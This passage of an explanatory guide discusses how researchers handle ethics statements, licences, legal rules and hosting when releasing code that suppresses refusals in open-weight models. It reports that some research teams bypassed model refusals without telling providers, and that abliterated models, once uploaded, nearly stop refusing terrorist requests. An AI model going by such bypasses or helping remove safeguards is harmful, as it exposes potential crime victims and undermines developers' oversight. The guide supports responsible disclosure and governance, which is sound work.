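Security conferences introduced ethics rules partly in response to disputes about particular studies. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed changes to Linux, an open-source operating system, without the community's consent. Many of the rules refer to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Its four principles are beneficence, respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

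In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table combines their comparison with details from the calls for papers.

| Conference | Who had to include an ethics section in 2026 | What authors had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Everyone | Everyone affected, harms reduced and remaining, and the reasons for doing and publishing the research |
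| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Everyone, even if the section only said "None" | Mainly vulnerabilities and human subjects |
| ACM CCS | Authors of papers that raise ethical concerns | Risks, benefits and steps to reduce harm, following USENIX's guidelines |
| NDSS | Some authors, depending on the paper | Negative consequences of doing and publishing the research |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Nobody | Benefits and harms |
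| ACM AsiaCCS | Nobody | Ethics in general, with only a sentence or two of guidance |

All six conferences reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

USENIX had the most detailed rules. It expected authors to list everyone the research might affect, including the research team, and to consider violations of rights as well as tangible harms such as financial loss. Authors had to describe both the harms they had reduced and the harms they had not. They also had to justify doing the research and publishing it as two separate decisions, and USENIX reminded them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

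USENIX told authors not to make a decision first and then look for an ethical argument to support it. Citing similar papers was not enough, because an action whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer be justified after technology and knowledge have changed. Approval from a university ethics board was also insufficient, because these boards may not understand security research.

The guidelines also covered the researchers' wellbeing, including whether junior members could make their own decisions about disturbing work. This applies to refusal experiments because someone may have to read the harmful answers to check the scoring, and in many groups that person will be a student.

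USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 conference but strongly encourages authors to write one. It expects established research methods to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. A team that submits code for suppressing refusals would be unwise to omit the appendix.

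The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has also changed its procedure for 2027. Authors complete an ethics field when they register a paper and add the ethics section to the final version if the paper is accepted. Anyone who presents a new tool or attack should discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm. This rule covers intervention code that suppresses refusals.

### Rules about withheld code

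Security conferences have separate rules on sharing artifacts, which matter to a team that plans to withhold some of its code. For 2027, USENIX requires every paper to include an Open Science appendix that explains how to get the artifacts or why the authors can't provide them. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make an artifact public. The 2026 rules gave the narrower example of keeping attack methods private until defences were in place. That example would have been a poor fit for work on open weights, because new defences can't be added to the copies people already have.

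USENIX also asks authors to give reviewers, in confidence, any artifacts they can share for review but not publish. The invented group could use this rule to let reviewers run its code for the fifth model, which would be better evidence than the group's own assurance. ACM CCS encourages authors to offer partial or redacted versions when they can't share everything, and warns that reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate its main contribution. One dangerous file doesn't justify withholding the others, and in its 2026 call for artifacts USENIX still expected authors to share everything else.

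### What machine-learning conferences ask for

Interpretability papers more often go to machine-learning conferences, which have generally asked for less. NeurIPS began requiring a broader-impact statement in 2020 and later replaced it with a checklist. The 2025 checklist included a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with a short justification. Taken literally, the question didn't cover code, so a team could have answered "not applicable" while releasing a script that disables refusals.

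ICML required an impact statement in 2025, but it supplied a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing in particular to discuss. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement without requiring one. Conferences revise these rules often, so a team should check the call for papers for the year it submits.

The same paper might therefore need a full page of analysis at one conference and almost nothing at another, even though its code would pose the same risk. An interpretability team can follow USENIX's 2026 guidelines wherever it publishes, and USENIX still recommends them to its own authors.

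It isn't clear that stricter rules lead to better decisions. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that USENIX had a rejection rate of over 20% in the first review cycle after it made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, mainly because sections were missing. But a missing section is much easier to detect than a thoughtless one. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with researchers asking a language model to write the section. Interviewees also found the rules complex and disliked how they changed every year and differed between conferences.

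### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito examined how researchers write about ethics when they publish autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a computer attack. These agents are usually meant for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Like code for suppressing refusals, an offensive agent is a working tool, so anyone who obtains it can use it for another purpose.

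They searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and found 215 candidate papers, of which 35 qualified. To include work that had appeared only as preprints, they also screened 186 papers that cited either of two early studies, and added 19. The final set covered 2023 to 2026 and excluded benchmarks and papers in which the agent was not the main contribution.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on 11 points they derived from the Menlo Report and the conferences' 2026 rules. For most points, they recorded whether the paper covered the subject explicitly, partially or not at all. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers from the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

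| What the paper reported | Papers (of 54) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment or its immediate target | 49 | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 | 68% |
| Recognition of dual-use risk | 31 | 57% |
| Release of code, or of offensive prompts without the code | 27 | 50% |
| Both positive and negative consequences | 24 | 44% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| Use of a safeguard bypass | 9 | 17% |
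| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision | 4 | 7% |
| A safeguard bypass reported to the model's provider | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the teams protected their own laboratories, for instance by running the agent in an isolated environment, but few described anything that would protect other people once the agent was public. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers commonly recognise the risk of misuse without reducing it. About four times as many teams recognised the risk as described a concrete measure against it.

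The size of this gap depends on what counts as a concrete measure. Happe and Cito counted reporting a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. They didn't count general advice about securing computers or withholding code without giving a reason, even though withholding code still keeps it from people who might misuse it. In 43% of the papers, the researchers didn't mention whether the agent was available.

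Happe and Cito also recalculated the figures using deliberately generous assumptions. They counted all unreleased code and all general advice as measures against misuse, and laboratory precautions as a sign that the researchers had recognised the risk. By this count, researchers recognised the risk in 96% of papers and included a countermeasure in 70%. The gap is then much smaller, but many teams may not have had the intentions these assumptions attribute to them.

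If general advice counts as a countermeasure, 52% of the researchers who recognised dual-use risk offered one, compared with 9% of the others. For concrete measures the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Researchers who recognised the risk were no less likely to release their work. Dual-use risk came up in 70% of the papers that released code or prompts and in 44% of those that didn't, perhaps because researchers who release something feel they should defend the decision.

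The finding about bypasses is the most relevant to interpretability. Nine teams deliberately got round a model's refusals to make their agents work, and none reported having told the provider. Three other teams, which reported no bypass, did contact providers about dangerous capabilities they had seen. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers now regard bypasses as a normal by-product of their work. A team writing an interpretability paper on refusal is less likely to overlook the bypass, because it is part of the main result, but may still see it as a scientific finding that need not be reported to the provider.

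The audit covers only what researchers wrote, so it would miss a team that warned a provider privately or consulted an ethics board without mentioning it. Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so they didn't break them. Happe, Cito and their collaborators wrote five of the 54 papers, and the audit marks these. The most important limit is that none of the 54 are interpretability papers, and the percentages may be quite different in a field whose researchers mostly want to understand models. Lent and colleagues found a similar lack of ethical discussion in papers on attacks and defences for language models, but nobody has done an equivalent audit of interpretability code.

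Happe and Cito expect the gap to survive compulsory ethics sections, because researchers can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harm. They would ask authors what concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it they accept. They also want authors to consider how better models would change the risk, which only two of the 54 papers did explicitly. An interpretability team should consider this too if its method may work on later models.

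### Common justifications and what they need to show

Researchers who release dual-use code often write that similar methods are already public. To support this claim, they should name the existing tools for the same models, give the date of their search, and state any ways their own code is better. For the invented group, the justification holds for the four older models but not the fifth.

A team that justifies releasing its code by saying that this raises awareness needs to identify an audience that didn't already know about the weakness and can act on it. Arditi and colleagues used this argument in 2024, so a team that repeats it has to explain what its own result adds, for example that a new design meant to be more robust has the same weakness. It also has to explain why the paper alone wouldn't raise enough awareness, since a regulator, for example, is unlikely to run the code.

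Broader claims about benefits are harder to test. In 72% of the papers Happe and Cito examined, researchers wrote that their agents would relieve a shortage of penetration testers or make security testing available to more people. Both would be benefits, but wider access also helps attackers. A team that relies on this argument should explain why the additional users will mostly be defenders, or why defenders will gain more from the tool than attackers.

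An ethics statement should explain how likely the code is to cause harm and what the team did to prevent it. Some teams write that users are responsible for what they do with the code. That is usually true, but it only addresses who is to blame after harm occurs. A team can believe that users would be fully to blame for misusing the code and still decide not to release it.

Others argue that attackers could rebuild the code anyway. A team can test this claim by asking a programmer outside the project to rebuild the method from the paper. It can then report how long the work took and how experienced the programmer was.

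### A weak statement

The group's first draft might look like this:

> We intend this work for educational and research purposes only. People could misuse our method, but similar techniques are already public, and we believe the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. We hope our findings will raise awareness of the limits of current safeguards. We do not condone malicious use and accept no responsibility for it.

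The draft recognises dual-use risk but proposes no measure against it, a combination Happe and Cito often found. It would fit almost any paper about attacking a language model. The claim about similar techniques is also misleading, because it hides the difference between the four older models and the fifth. The draft's worst fault is that it doesn't mention that the group has withheld code, deleted weights and notified four developers.

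### A strong statement

The group can again begin by listing the people its work affects. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which a research lab wrote to improve its own process, focuses on this step and includes worked examples from the lab's papers. The group's list should include people who might misuse the code, because considering their goals helps identify their victims. Only 17 of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit listed attackers among the people affected.

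Suppose the group has tested its public code on the fifth model, here called Model E, and found that it doesn't work. One of the outside reviewers has also run the withheld code. The statement could then read:

> Our code suppresses refusals in open-weight models, and people could use it to get help with serious crimes. The victims of such crimes are most at risk, but our work also affects the models' developers, companies that use the models in products, and other researchers. In the week before publication, we searched for existing tools and altered models, and found several altered copies of the four older models and public tools that work on them. We are releasing our code for these models because we think it adds little risk and lets others test our main claim, though it may make altering them slightly easier. We found no altered copy of Model E and no tool that works well on it, so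 we are withholding our code and computed data for Model E, and some details of its design. Our public code does not suppress Model E's refusals, but a skilled programmer could probably write a version that does. Readers can check our published figures for Model E but cannot repeat the experiment. A researcher outside our group ran the withheld code and obtained the same result. We have deleted all altered weights and withheld prompts that contain specialist detail. Only group members who had volunteered read the models' harmful answers, and they could stop at any time. We notified all four developers 28 days before publication. One found an error in our experiment, which we corrected, and one did not reply. The developer of Model E asked for three months to test a successor. We are publishing the paper now but will keep the withheld code private for at least those three months. The developers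 cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Our method may also work on later and more capable models, which would increase the risk. We will review our decision about the withheld code in six months, or sooner if others release working tools for Model E. We recommend that companies using any of these models add separate filters and not rely on refusal alone. We decided to publish because companies and developers can act on this evidence now, and we accept that some people may misuse what we release.

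This statement is under 400 words, so it would fit within the single page that USENIX allowed in 2026. Most of its sentences are specific enough for a reader to check and prove wrong. A reader could search for an altered copy of Model E, try the public code on it, or ask a developer whether the notice arrived. A reader who accepts every fact might still think that the group should have withheld the code for the older models. The group would then have to defend its claim that this code adds little risk, and the critic would know what evidence could refute it.

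The group can't easily change the statement after the paper appears, but it can edit the README at any time. If someone finds that a small change makes the public code work on Model E, the group should remove the code, tell the developer, and correct the README the same day without describing the code change. USENIX's 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers take responsibility for harm they didn't foresee and document what they did about it. The group would therefore have to add a correction to the paper too, since the sentence about Model E would no longer be true.

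## Choosing a licence

The group's README and ethics statement explain what its code does, but neither gives anyone permission to use it. Copyright law reserves copying and modification to a work's owner, so careful researchers will hesitate to build on code that has no licence, but people planning a crime won't. A licence therefore affects honest use much more than misuse.

### What a licence can control

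A licence is the copyright owner's permission to copy, change and share a work under certain conditions, such as keeping the owner's name on it or not selling it. If someone breaks a condition, the permission may end, and further copying may infringe the copyright.

The conditions have force mainly where people would otherwise need permission, so code, data and weights may need different terms. Copyright protects code that people write. In the US it doesn't protect code that an AI system wrote without enough human contribution, which could be a problem for a group that let a coding agent do most of the programming. Prompts that somebody composed usually qualify for protection, but the bare figures in a results table don't, because they are facts. (The EU gives the makers of databases a separate right.)

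Weights are the hardest case because they come from training rather than a human author. Klyman (2024) reviewed the rules that 30 developers set for users of their models in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, and noted that it is unclear whether copyright covers models. If it doesn't, a licence for weights may still work as a contract, but it would bind only the people who agreed to it.

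Software licences also suit data poorly because many of their rules concern source code. Researchers often use a Creative Commons licence for data instead. Under the Open Definition, a standard for data and other knowledge, material is open if anyone can use, modify and share it, "subject, at most, to measures that preserve provenance and openness". The Creative Commons licence that requires only credit meets this standard, unlike the version that bans commercial use.

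A university may own its researchers' code, so the group should ask its technology-transfer office before choosing a licence. The choice is also hard to reverse, because even if the owner stops offering the code under a permissive licence, people who already have copies can generally keep using and sharing them.

### Four kinds of licence

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the ten criteria usually used to judge whether a software licence is open source. The sixth bars a licence from limiting the fields in which people use a program, such as business or genetic research, and another bars it from excluding any person or group. An open-source licence may remind users to obey export laws, but it can't make those laws a condition of the licence.

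| Kind | What it permits | Do its limits pass to derivatives? | Open source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Any use, including in closed commercial products | Only the duty to keep certain notices | Yes |
| Share-alike (GPL, AGPL) | Any use | Yes. Anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code on the same terms | Yes |
| Research-only | Research, and sometimes evaluation | Depends on the wording | No |
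| Use-restricted (Responsible AI Licenses) | Copying, changing and sharing, except for a list of banned uses | Yes. Anyone who passes the work on must pass on the bans | No |

Apache 2.0 has two small differences from MIT: it expressly grants rights under the contributors' patents, and it requires people who change a file to mark it as changed. Marking changes is useful for safety-bypass code because a stranger may extend it to a new model and share the result under a similar name.

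Share-alike licences don't restrict misuse. Someone who runs GPL code privately has no duty to share it. The AGPL extends the duty to share source code to people who offer a modified program over a network, so the operator of an "uncensored" chatbot might have to publish improvements to the code that suppresses refusals, which would put better bypass tools into circulation. The AGPL also normally covers only the program, so altering a model with an AGPL tool doesn't by itself bring the model under the licence.

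The wording of a research-only licence affects who can use the code. One NVIDIA licence limits a work and everything derived from it to non-commercial use, which it defines as "research or evaluation purposes only", while NVIDIA itself may use the work commercially. A university that copied this definition but left out "evaluation" could make its code unusable for the developers it most wants to reach. The group in the invented case hopes that companies will test their next models with its method, and a company's lawyers might well regard such a test as commercial.

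Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) came from people who wanted to share models openly without approving every use. Hugging Face promoted them in 2023 for language models such as BLOOM, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. They suit a general-purpose model reasonably well, since its owner can ban fraud or harassment and allow other uses. They suit intervention code less well, because the licence can hardly ban the removal of safeguards when that is what the code does. It would have to ban the harmful acts that might follow, most of which are already crimes.

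Use restrictions can also hinder well-intentioned people. The GPL forbids adding further restrictions, so a researcher can't distribute a single program that combines GPL code with RAIL code, although the Open Source Initiative says that distributing the two side by side is fine. Klyman observes that some developers leave use restrictions off research models because the restrictions could deter safety testing.

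Well-known interpretability projects mostly use permissive licences. TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight, three libraries for studying internal states, have used the MIT licence, and pyvene, a Stanford library for interventions, has used Apache 2.0. Heretic, which automates the removal of refusals, uses the AGPL. This is a small sample, and the first four are general tools not specifically connected to refusal. Still, none of these licences restricts what people may use the code for, and a team that adds such a restriction will probably get questions from colleagues who want to combine its code with these libraries.

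### The original model's terms

A team can license its own code as it likes, but it can't grant rights in someone else's model. If it alters a model and publishes the weights, the original licence still applies to them, so labelling them "MIT" on the download page doesn't remove any stricter terms.

Many developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users must not do. Klyman found 127 different restrictions across 30 policies. A policy can be binding even when it is a separate document. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, makes the policy part of the agreement. A model card describes a model and its intended uses, but it isn't an enforceable contract, so using a model in a way that its card discourages doesn't break the licence.

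For interpretability, the important terms are those that forbid removing a model's safeguards. Some models have such terms, which may apply well before anyone publishes altered weights. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans circumventing or removing safety measures. The near-identical clause for Chameleon, another Meta model, also bans any attempt to "facilitate" such removal. On a plain reading, someone who accepted the Chameleon terms and then published intervention code for the model would break them, even if they had deleted every altered copy.

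NVIDIA has changed its licence terms on safety guardrails more than once. An earlier licence automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed or weakened a guardrail, with no exception. The October 2025 version ends those rights only if the user bypasses a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A researcher who briefly suppresses refusal on a private computer has arguably bypassed a guardrail, but could argue that a locked laboratory machine, to which nobody else can send requests, is a suitable substitute for that use. The argument is sensible, but a university would probably not want to risk being the first to make it in court.

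NVIDIA (2026) then published a new Open Model Agreement in April with no guardrail clause. Meta made a similar move in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, called this a true open-source licence, unlike Llama's, but said the model isn't fully open source because Meta released the weights without the training data and code.

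| Terms | Date | On removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 policy | 2025 | Forbidden, though researchers can ask Meta for permission |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | October 2025 | Rights end unless the user has a similar guardrail |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | April 2026 | No restriction |
| Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | August 2026 | No restriction |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also has an Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT licence. A team could therefore avoid terms that forbid this work by studying only permissively licensed models, which is sensible when the choice of model doesn't affect the result. But if researchers always do this, the refusals of models with restrictive terms will receive less independent testing, and users of those models will know less about how fragile the refusals are.

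The terms can also depend on where a team downloads the model. On NVIDIA's download page for *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, NVIDIA's own agreement governs use of the download, and the MIT licence is listed as additional information. A team should save a copy of the terms and the page's address on the day it downloads the weights.

The terms also require users of NVIDIA's models to indemnify the company, which means covering its costs if a third party makes a claim over their use or distribution of the model. NVIDIA kept this duty when it dropped the guardrail clause, and Klyman quotes a similar one from Meta's Llama licences. If a university published altered weights and a victim of their misuse sued the original developer, the developer could ask the university to pay. For a university's lawyers, this may be a stronger reason not to publish altered weights than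 any clause about safeguards.

A licence can also exclude users because of where they are based. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to companies and individuals based in the EU. Staff in Europe may use them if they work for an organisation based elsewhere. A research group at a European university would need to ask Meta about its position before starting. Researchers whose work the terms prohibit can also send Meta a detailed request, which it considers case by case. A team should do this before the experiment, since asking for permission then is much easier than excusing a breach once a paper is in review.

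### Who could enforce a licence

Suppose a team publishes its code under a licence that bans criminal use, and a stranger uses the code to get help with a fraud. The victim can't sue under the licence because they aren't a party to it. Only the copyright owner can sue, and that may be the university. In the US, the owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing, which research groups rarely do.

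Courts enforce the conditions of free software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the developer of free model-railway software could claim copyright infringement when a company ignored conditions about giving credit. That case concerned ordinary code and an identifiable company. Copyright may not cover model weights at all, so a restriction on the team's code has a firmer legal basis than the same restriction on a model.

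Klyman cites an argument that RAIL restrictions don't work against later users: if a developer licenses a model to one person, who passes it to another, the first recipient has no duty to act against the second, and the developer can't sue the second. The GPL deals with this by giving every recipient a licence directly from the original developer. A team that wants a use-restricted licence should check that it does the same.

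No licence covers the idea behind the code. US copyright law expressly excludes procedures and methods of operation, so a programmer who reads the paper and writes a new version is not bound by the team's licence. Withholding the code has the same weakness, and coding agents like those of Fang and colleagues are making it easier to rebuild code from a paper. A patent could cover the method, but the team would have to publish the method to get one, and then find and sue infringers.

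Finding people who break the licence would often be impossible. In the US, a copyright owner can use a subpoena to make a hosting platform identify someone who uploaded an infringing copy, though the platform may know only a throwaway email address. A person who runs the code at home leaves nothing to trace. Meta acknowledges on its FAQ page that it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers. It relies partly on tips, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed use.

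In Klyman's review, developers with open weights banned an average of 24.5 uses each, compared with 20 for the others, although they had far less power to enforce the bans. This may be because a long list has fewer drawbacks when nobody can enforce it against individuals, as Klyman suggests. Klyman's other explanations are that open developers often copy a standard list and that the sample leaves out the many open developers with no policy.

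At the time of Klyman's survey in April 2024, developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. There still appears to be no reported judgment against anyone for removing an open model's refusals in breach of its licence. Since thousands of altered models are public, this suggests that developers have either not tried very hard to enforce their licences or prefer to send takedown requests, which leave less of a public record.

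A licence restriction can have some effect even without a lawsuit. Klyman expects companies to comply because they avoid legal risk, and notes that most users don't want to produce banned content anyway. A restriction can also give a platform a reason to remove material. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), count licensing among the methods platforms use to moderate models, but think it may be unsustainable. For code that suppresses refusals, the likely benefit is that companies won't build it into public products, which could reach many people who would never run research code themselves.

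### US anti-circumvention law

Breaking a digital lock can be illegal in the US even when it infringes no copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice.

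In the last round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported such research, but the Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. "It simply is not within the scope of 1201," said Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She added that the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research.

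The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption was partly good news for researchers, because a technique that isn't circumvention doesn't need one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets the decision this way, but warns that it gives researchers no safe harbour and that breaking encryption remains risky. The Center had campaigned for the policy its analysis supports, so a cautious team shouldn't treat the analysis as neutral legal advice.

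The reasoning seems sound for downloaded weights, because someone with an open-weight model already has the entire file. Trained refusal affects what the model writes and doesn't lock the user out of anything, so suppressing it probably isn't circumvention. The answer could differ if a developer shipped encrypted weights and a researcher broke the encryption to reach the internal states.

Even a granted exemption would not have fully protected anyone who publishes code. Section 1201's temporary exemptions apply to the act of circumvention, but not to the section's separate ban on distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose.

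The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) announced in June that another round had begun. Exemptions renewed in this round will last from October 2027 to October 2030. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the 2024 refusal was also due to a lack of evidence that section 1201 had deterred much research. If a class proposed in this round covers AI research, a team that dropped a project for fear of the law could help by submitting a dated account of what it abandoned and why.

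### The EU AI Act and altered weights

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and, as Klyman notes, to disclose any acceptable use policy to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The Act doesn't require them to enforce the policy. Chinese rules go further and require providers of AI services to act against illegal use, for instance by suspending service.

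A researcher who uploads altered weights probably doesn't become the model's provider by doing so. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppressing refusal with a method that needs as little computing power as that of Arditi and colleagues falls far below this threshold, though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

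The Act's open-source provisions would matter only to someone who counted as a provider. They remove some of the documentation duties if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They don't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A research-only licence would forfeit the exemption and so bring more paperwork than a permissive one, although these duties are unlikely to arise for altered weights under either licence.

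The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A group that keeps its altered weights in the laboratory easily qualifies, but "solely" becomes difficult to defend once anyone can download the weights for any purpose. Someone who then builds a chatbot or another product on them may have duties of their own, and the open-source provisions don't excuse practices that the Act bans outright. Criminal law and the original licence also still apply, so the lack of a duty under the Act doesn't mean that a release is safe.

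### The invented group's licences

Suppose Model E and three of the four older models have Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. The fourth older model comes from the developer who found the mistake in the experiment, and its terms forbid removing safety measures or helping others to do so. The group noticed this only when a reviewer asked, and wrote to the developer at once. The developer agreed in writing to the experiment and to publication of the code. If the developer had refused, the group would have had to remove that model from the public code and correct the group's ethics statement.

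| File | Terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention and analysis code | Apache 2.0 | Lets companies and researchers test the method; changed files must carry a notice |
| Results table and the group's own published prompts | Creative Commons, with credit | Easy to reuse and correct |
| Prompts from earlier collections | No new licence | The group only lists the items; the original terms apply |
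| Computed data for one older model | Creative Commons, with credit | The group picks a model whose own licence is permissive |
| Withheld code for Model E | A signed agreement with each recipient | The group knows who has a copy |

The student argues for releasing the code under a RAIL licence because the group ought to state what it considers unacceptable. The supervisor replies that the README can state this without making the code harder to combine with other tools. Both positions are reasonable, but a permissive licence is the better choice because the group wants developers to run the code on their next models, and this kind of licence gives their lawyers the least to worry about. If the code were the first working tool for a popular model, there would be a stronger case for restricting commercial use, but also for not publishing the code.

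A strict research-only agreement is most useful for the withheld code. Each recipient signs the agreement, promising to use the code only to check the result and not to pass it on. If a copy leaks, the group has a short list of people to ask. The group should have arranged this before sending the code to the outside reviewer and Model E's developer, and it is now asking both to sign.

The README should also list each of the four models with its licence and where the group downloaded it. The written permission covers only the group, so the README should include a note that anyone else who wants to repeat the experiment on that model will first need to ask its developer for permission.

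## Choosing a host and controlling access

The group's licences set out what people may do with its files, but the host largely determines who can get them. Hosts have their own rules about dual-use material, and they differ in how far they let a team limit access or change its decision later.

### GitHub's rules

GitHub, where most researchers publish code, openly supports dual-use security research. It considers research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits a net benefit to security, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It adopted this position in 2021 after a month of public comment. According to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, people could have misread the earlier, broader wording as hostile to dual-use projects.

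GitHub forbids using the platform itself in an unlawful attack, such as by delivering malware to victims' computers. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular copy of dual-use content to disrupt an attack in progress. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes content only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and owners can appeal.

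GitHub is unlikely to restrict code that suppresses refusals, because someone who runs the code at home to get help with a fraud isn't using GitHub to attack anyone. A team therefore can't rely on GitHub to catch a bad decision to publish.

GitHub's separate policy on *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* is more likely to cause problems. It bans projects that encourage people to use AI tools to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, which can include its settings, marketing, README, links and the help its maintainers give. General code for studying refusal doesn't promote any of these uses, but a README that demonstrated the code by producing extremist propaganda might. A safer demonstration would use a mild request that the model normally refuses.

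GitHub also runs npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages with a single command, and it doesn't regard npm as a platform for research. Most interpretability code is in Python, so that policy rarely applies directly, but the distinction between repositories and packages is still useful. People who want to use code from a repository have to find it, follow the instructions and set it up. A package removes most of that work and lets other programs install the code automatically. A team loses little by not making a package, because people can check a paper without one.

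### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its best-known dispute over a harmful model. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained an open-weight model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. He used bots to post thousands of model-written messages on the board, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

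Hugging Face at first kept the model up, on condition that the model's page and Kilcher's video clearly warned about its problems. It also switched off the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser. Many AI researchers still objected, especially to the experiment on unsuspecting forum users. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm. Hugging Face later disabled downloads too, but people had already copied the model, and it remained available elsewhere.

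The warnings described what people were downloading but didn't prevent anyone from using it. Switching off the widget limited use more, because it excluded people who couldn't run a model themselves but still let researchers study the weights. This is a reasonable compromise for a model that few people can run, but programs such as Ollama have since made running a downloaded model much easier.

### Hugging Face's rules now

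By June 2023 Hugging Face was updating its content policy. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value and encourages repository owners and users to settle disputes in public discussions, with the company "intervening only when necessary". The site also lets visitors flag content and lets authors mark a repository as unsuitable for some audiences.

The policy bans content by purpose. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause against content that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to generate malicious code. The clause doesn't settle whether people may upload a model whose refusals they have removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that removing a model's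 safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for cyberattacks.

Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the text that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026. ConductAtlas's automated summary applies this duty to all users, but the page also labels the clause as one for Australian users, so a team outside Australia should check with Hugging Face whether it applies. If it does, uploading an altered model that answers almost everything would be difficult to reconcile with the duty, unless the uploader has added some other protection against those two uses.

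Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. It can also moderate material outside the listed categories as machine learning creates new risks, so an upload that breaks no specific rule may still be removed. ConductAtlas notes that this clause doesn't define the criteria or promise notice. Copyright complaints have a separate procedure: if an uploader sends a valid reply, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action. A developer whose licence forbids altered copies might use this procedure, if copyright covers weights at all.

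Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered version of the model, behind conditions users had to accept. Other accounts still hosted models marketed for cyberattacks, and the makers of one claimed it could produce working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

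A rule based on advertised purpose also misses much of the risk. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* covers a larger round of tests by Tech Against Terrorism, in which every abliterated model failed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing terrorist requests before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. That drop does not depend on what the uploader writes on the download page. The organisation also counted more than 29,000 repositories with models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards, so removing all of them would be a much broader policy than removing the few with criminal-sounding names.

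Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code through a partnership with the security company Protect AI, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The scan protects users from downloading infected files. It doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a clean result is little evidence about the risk of misuse.

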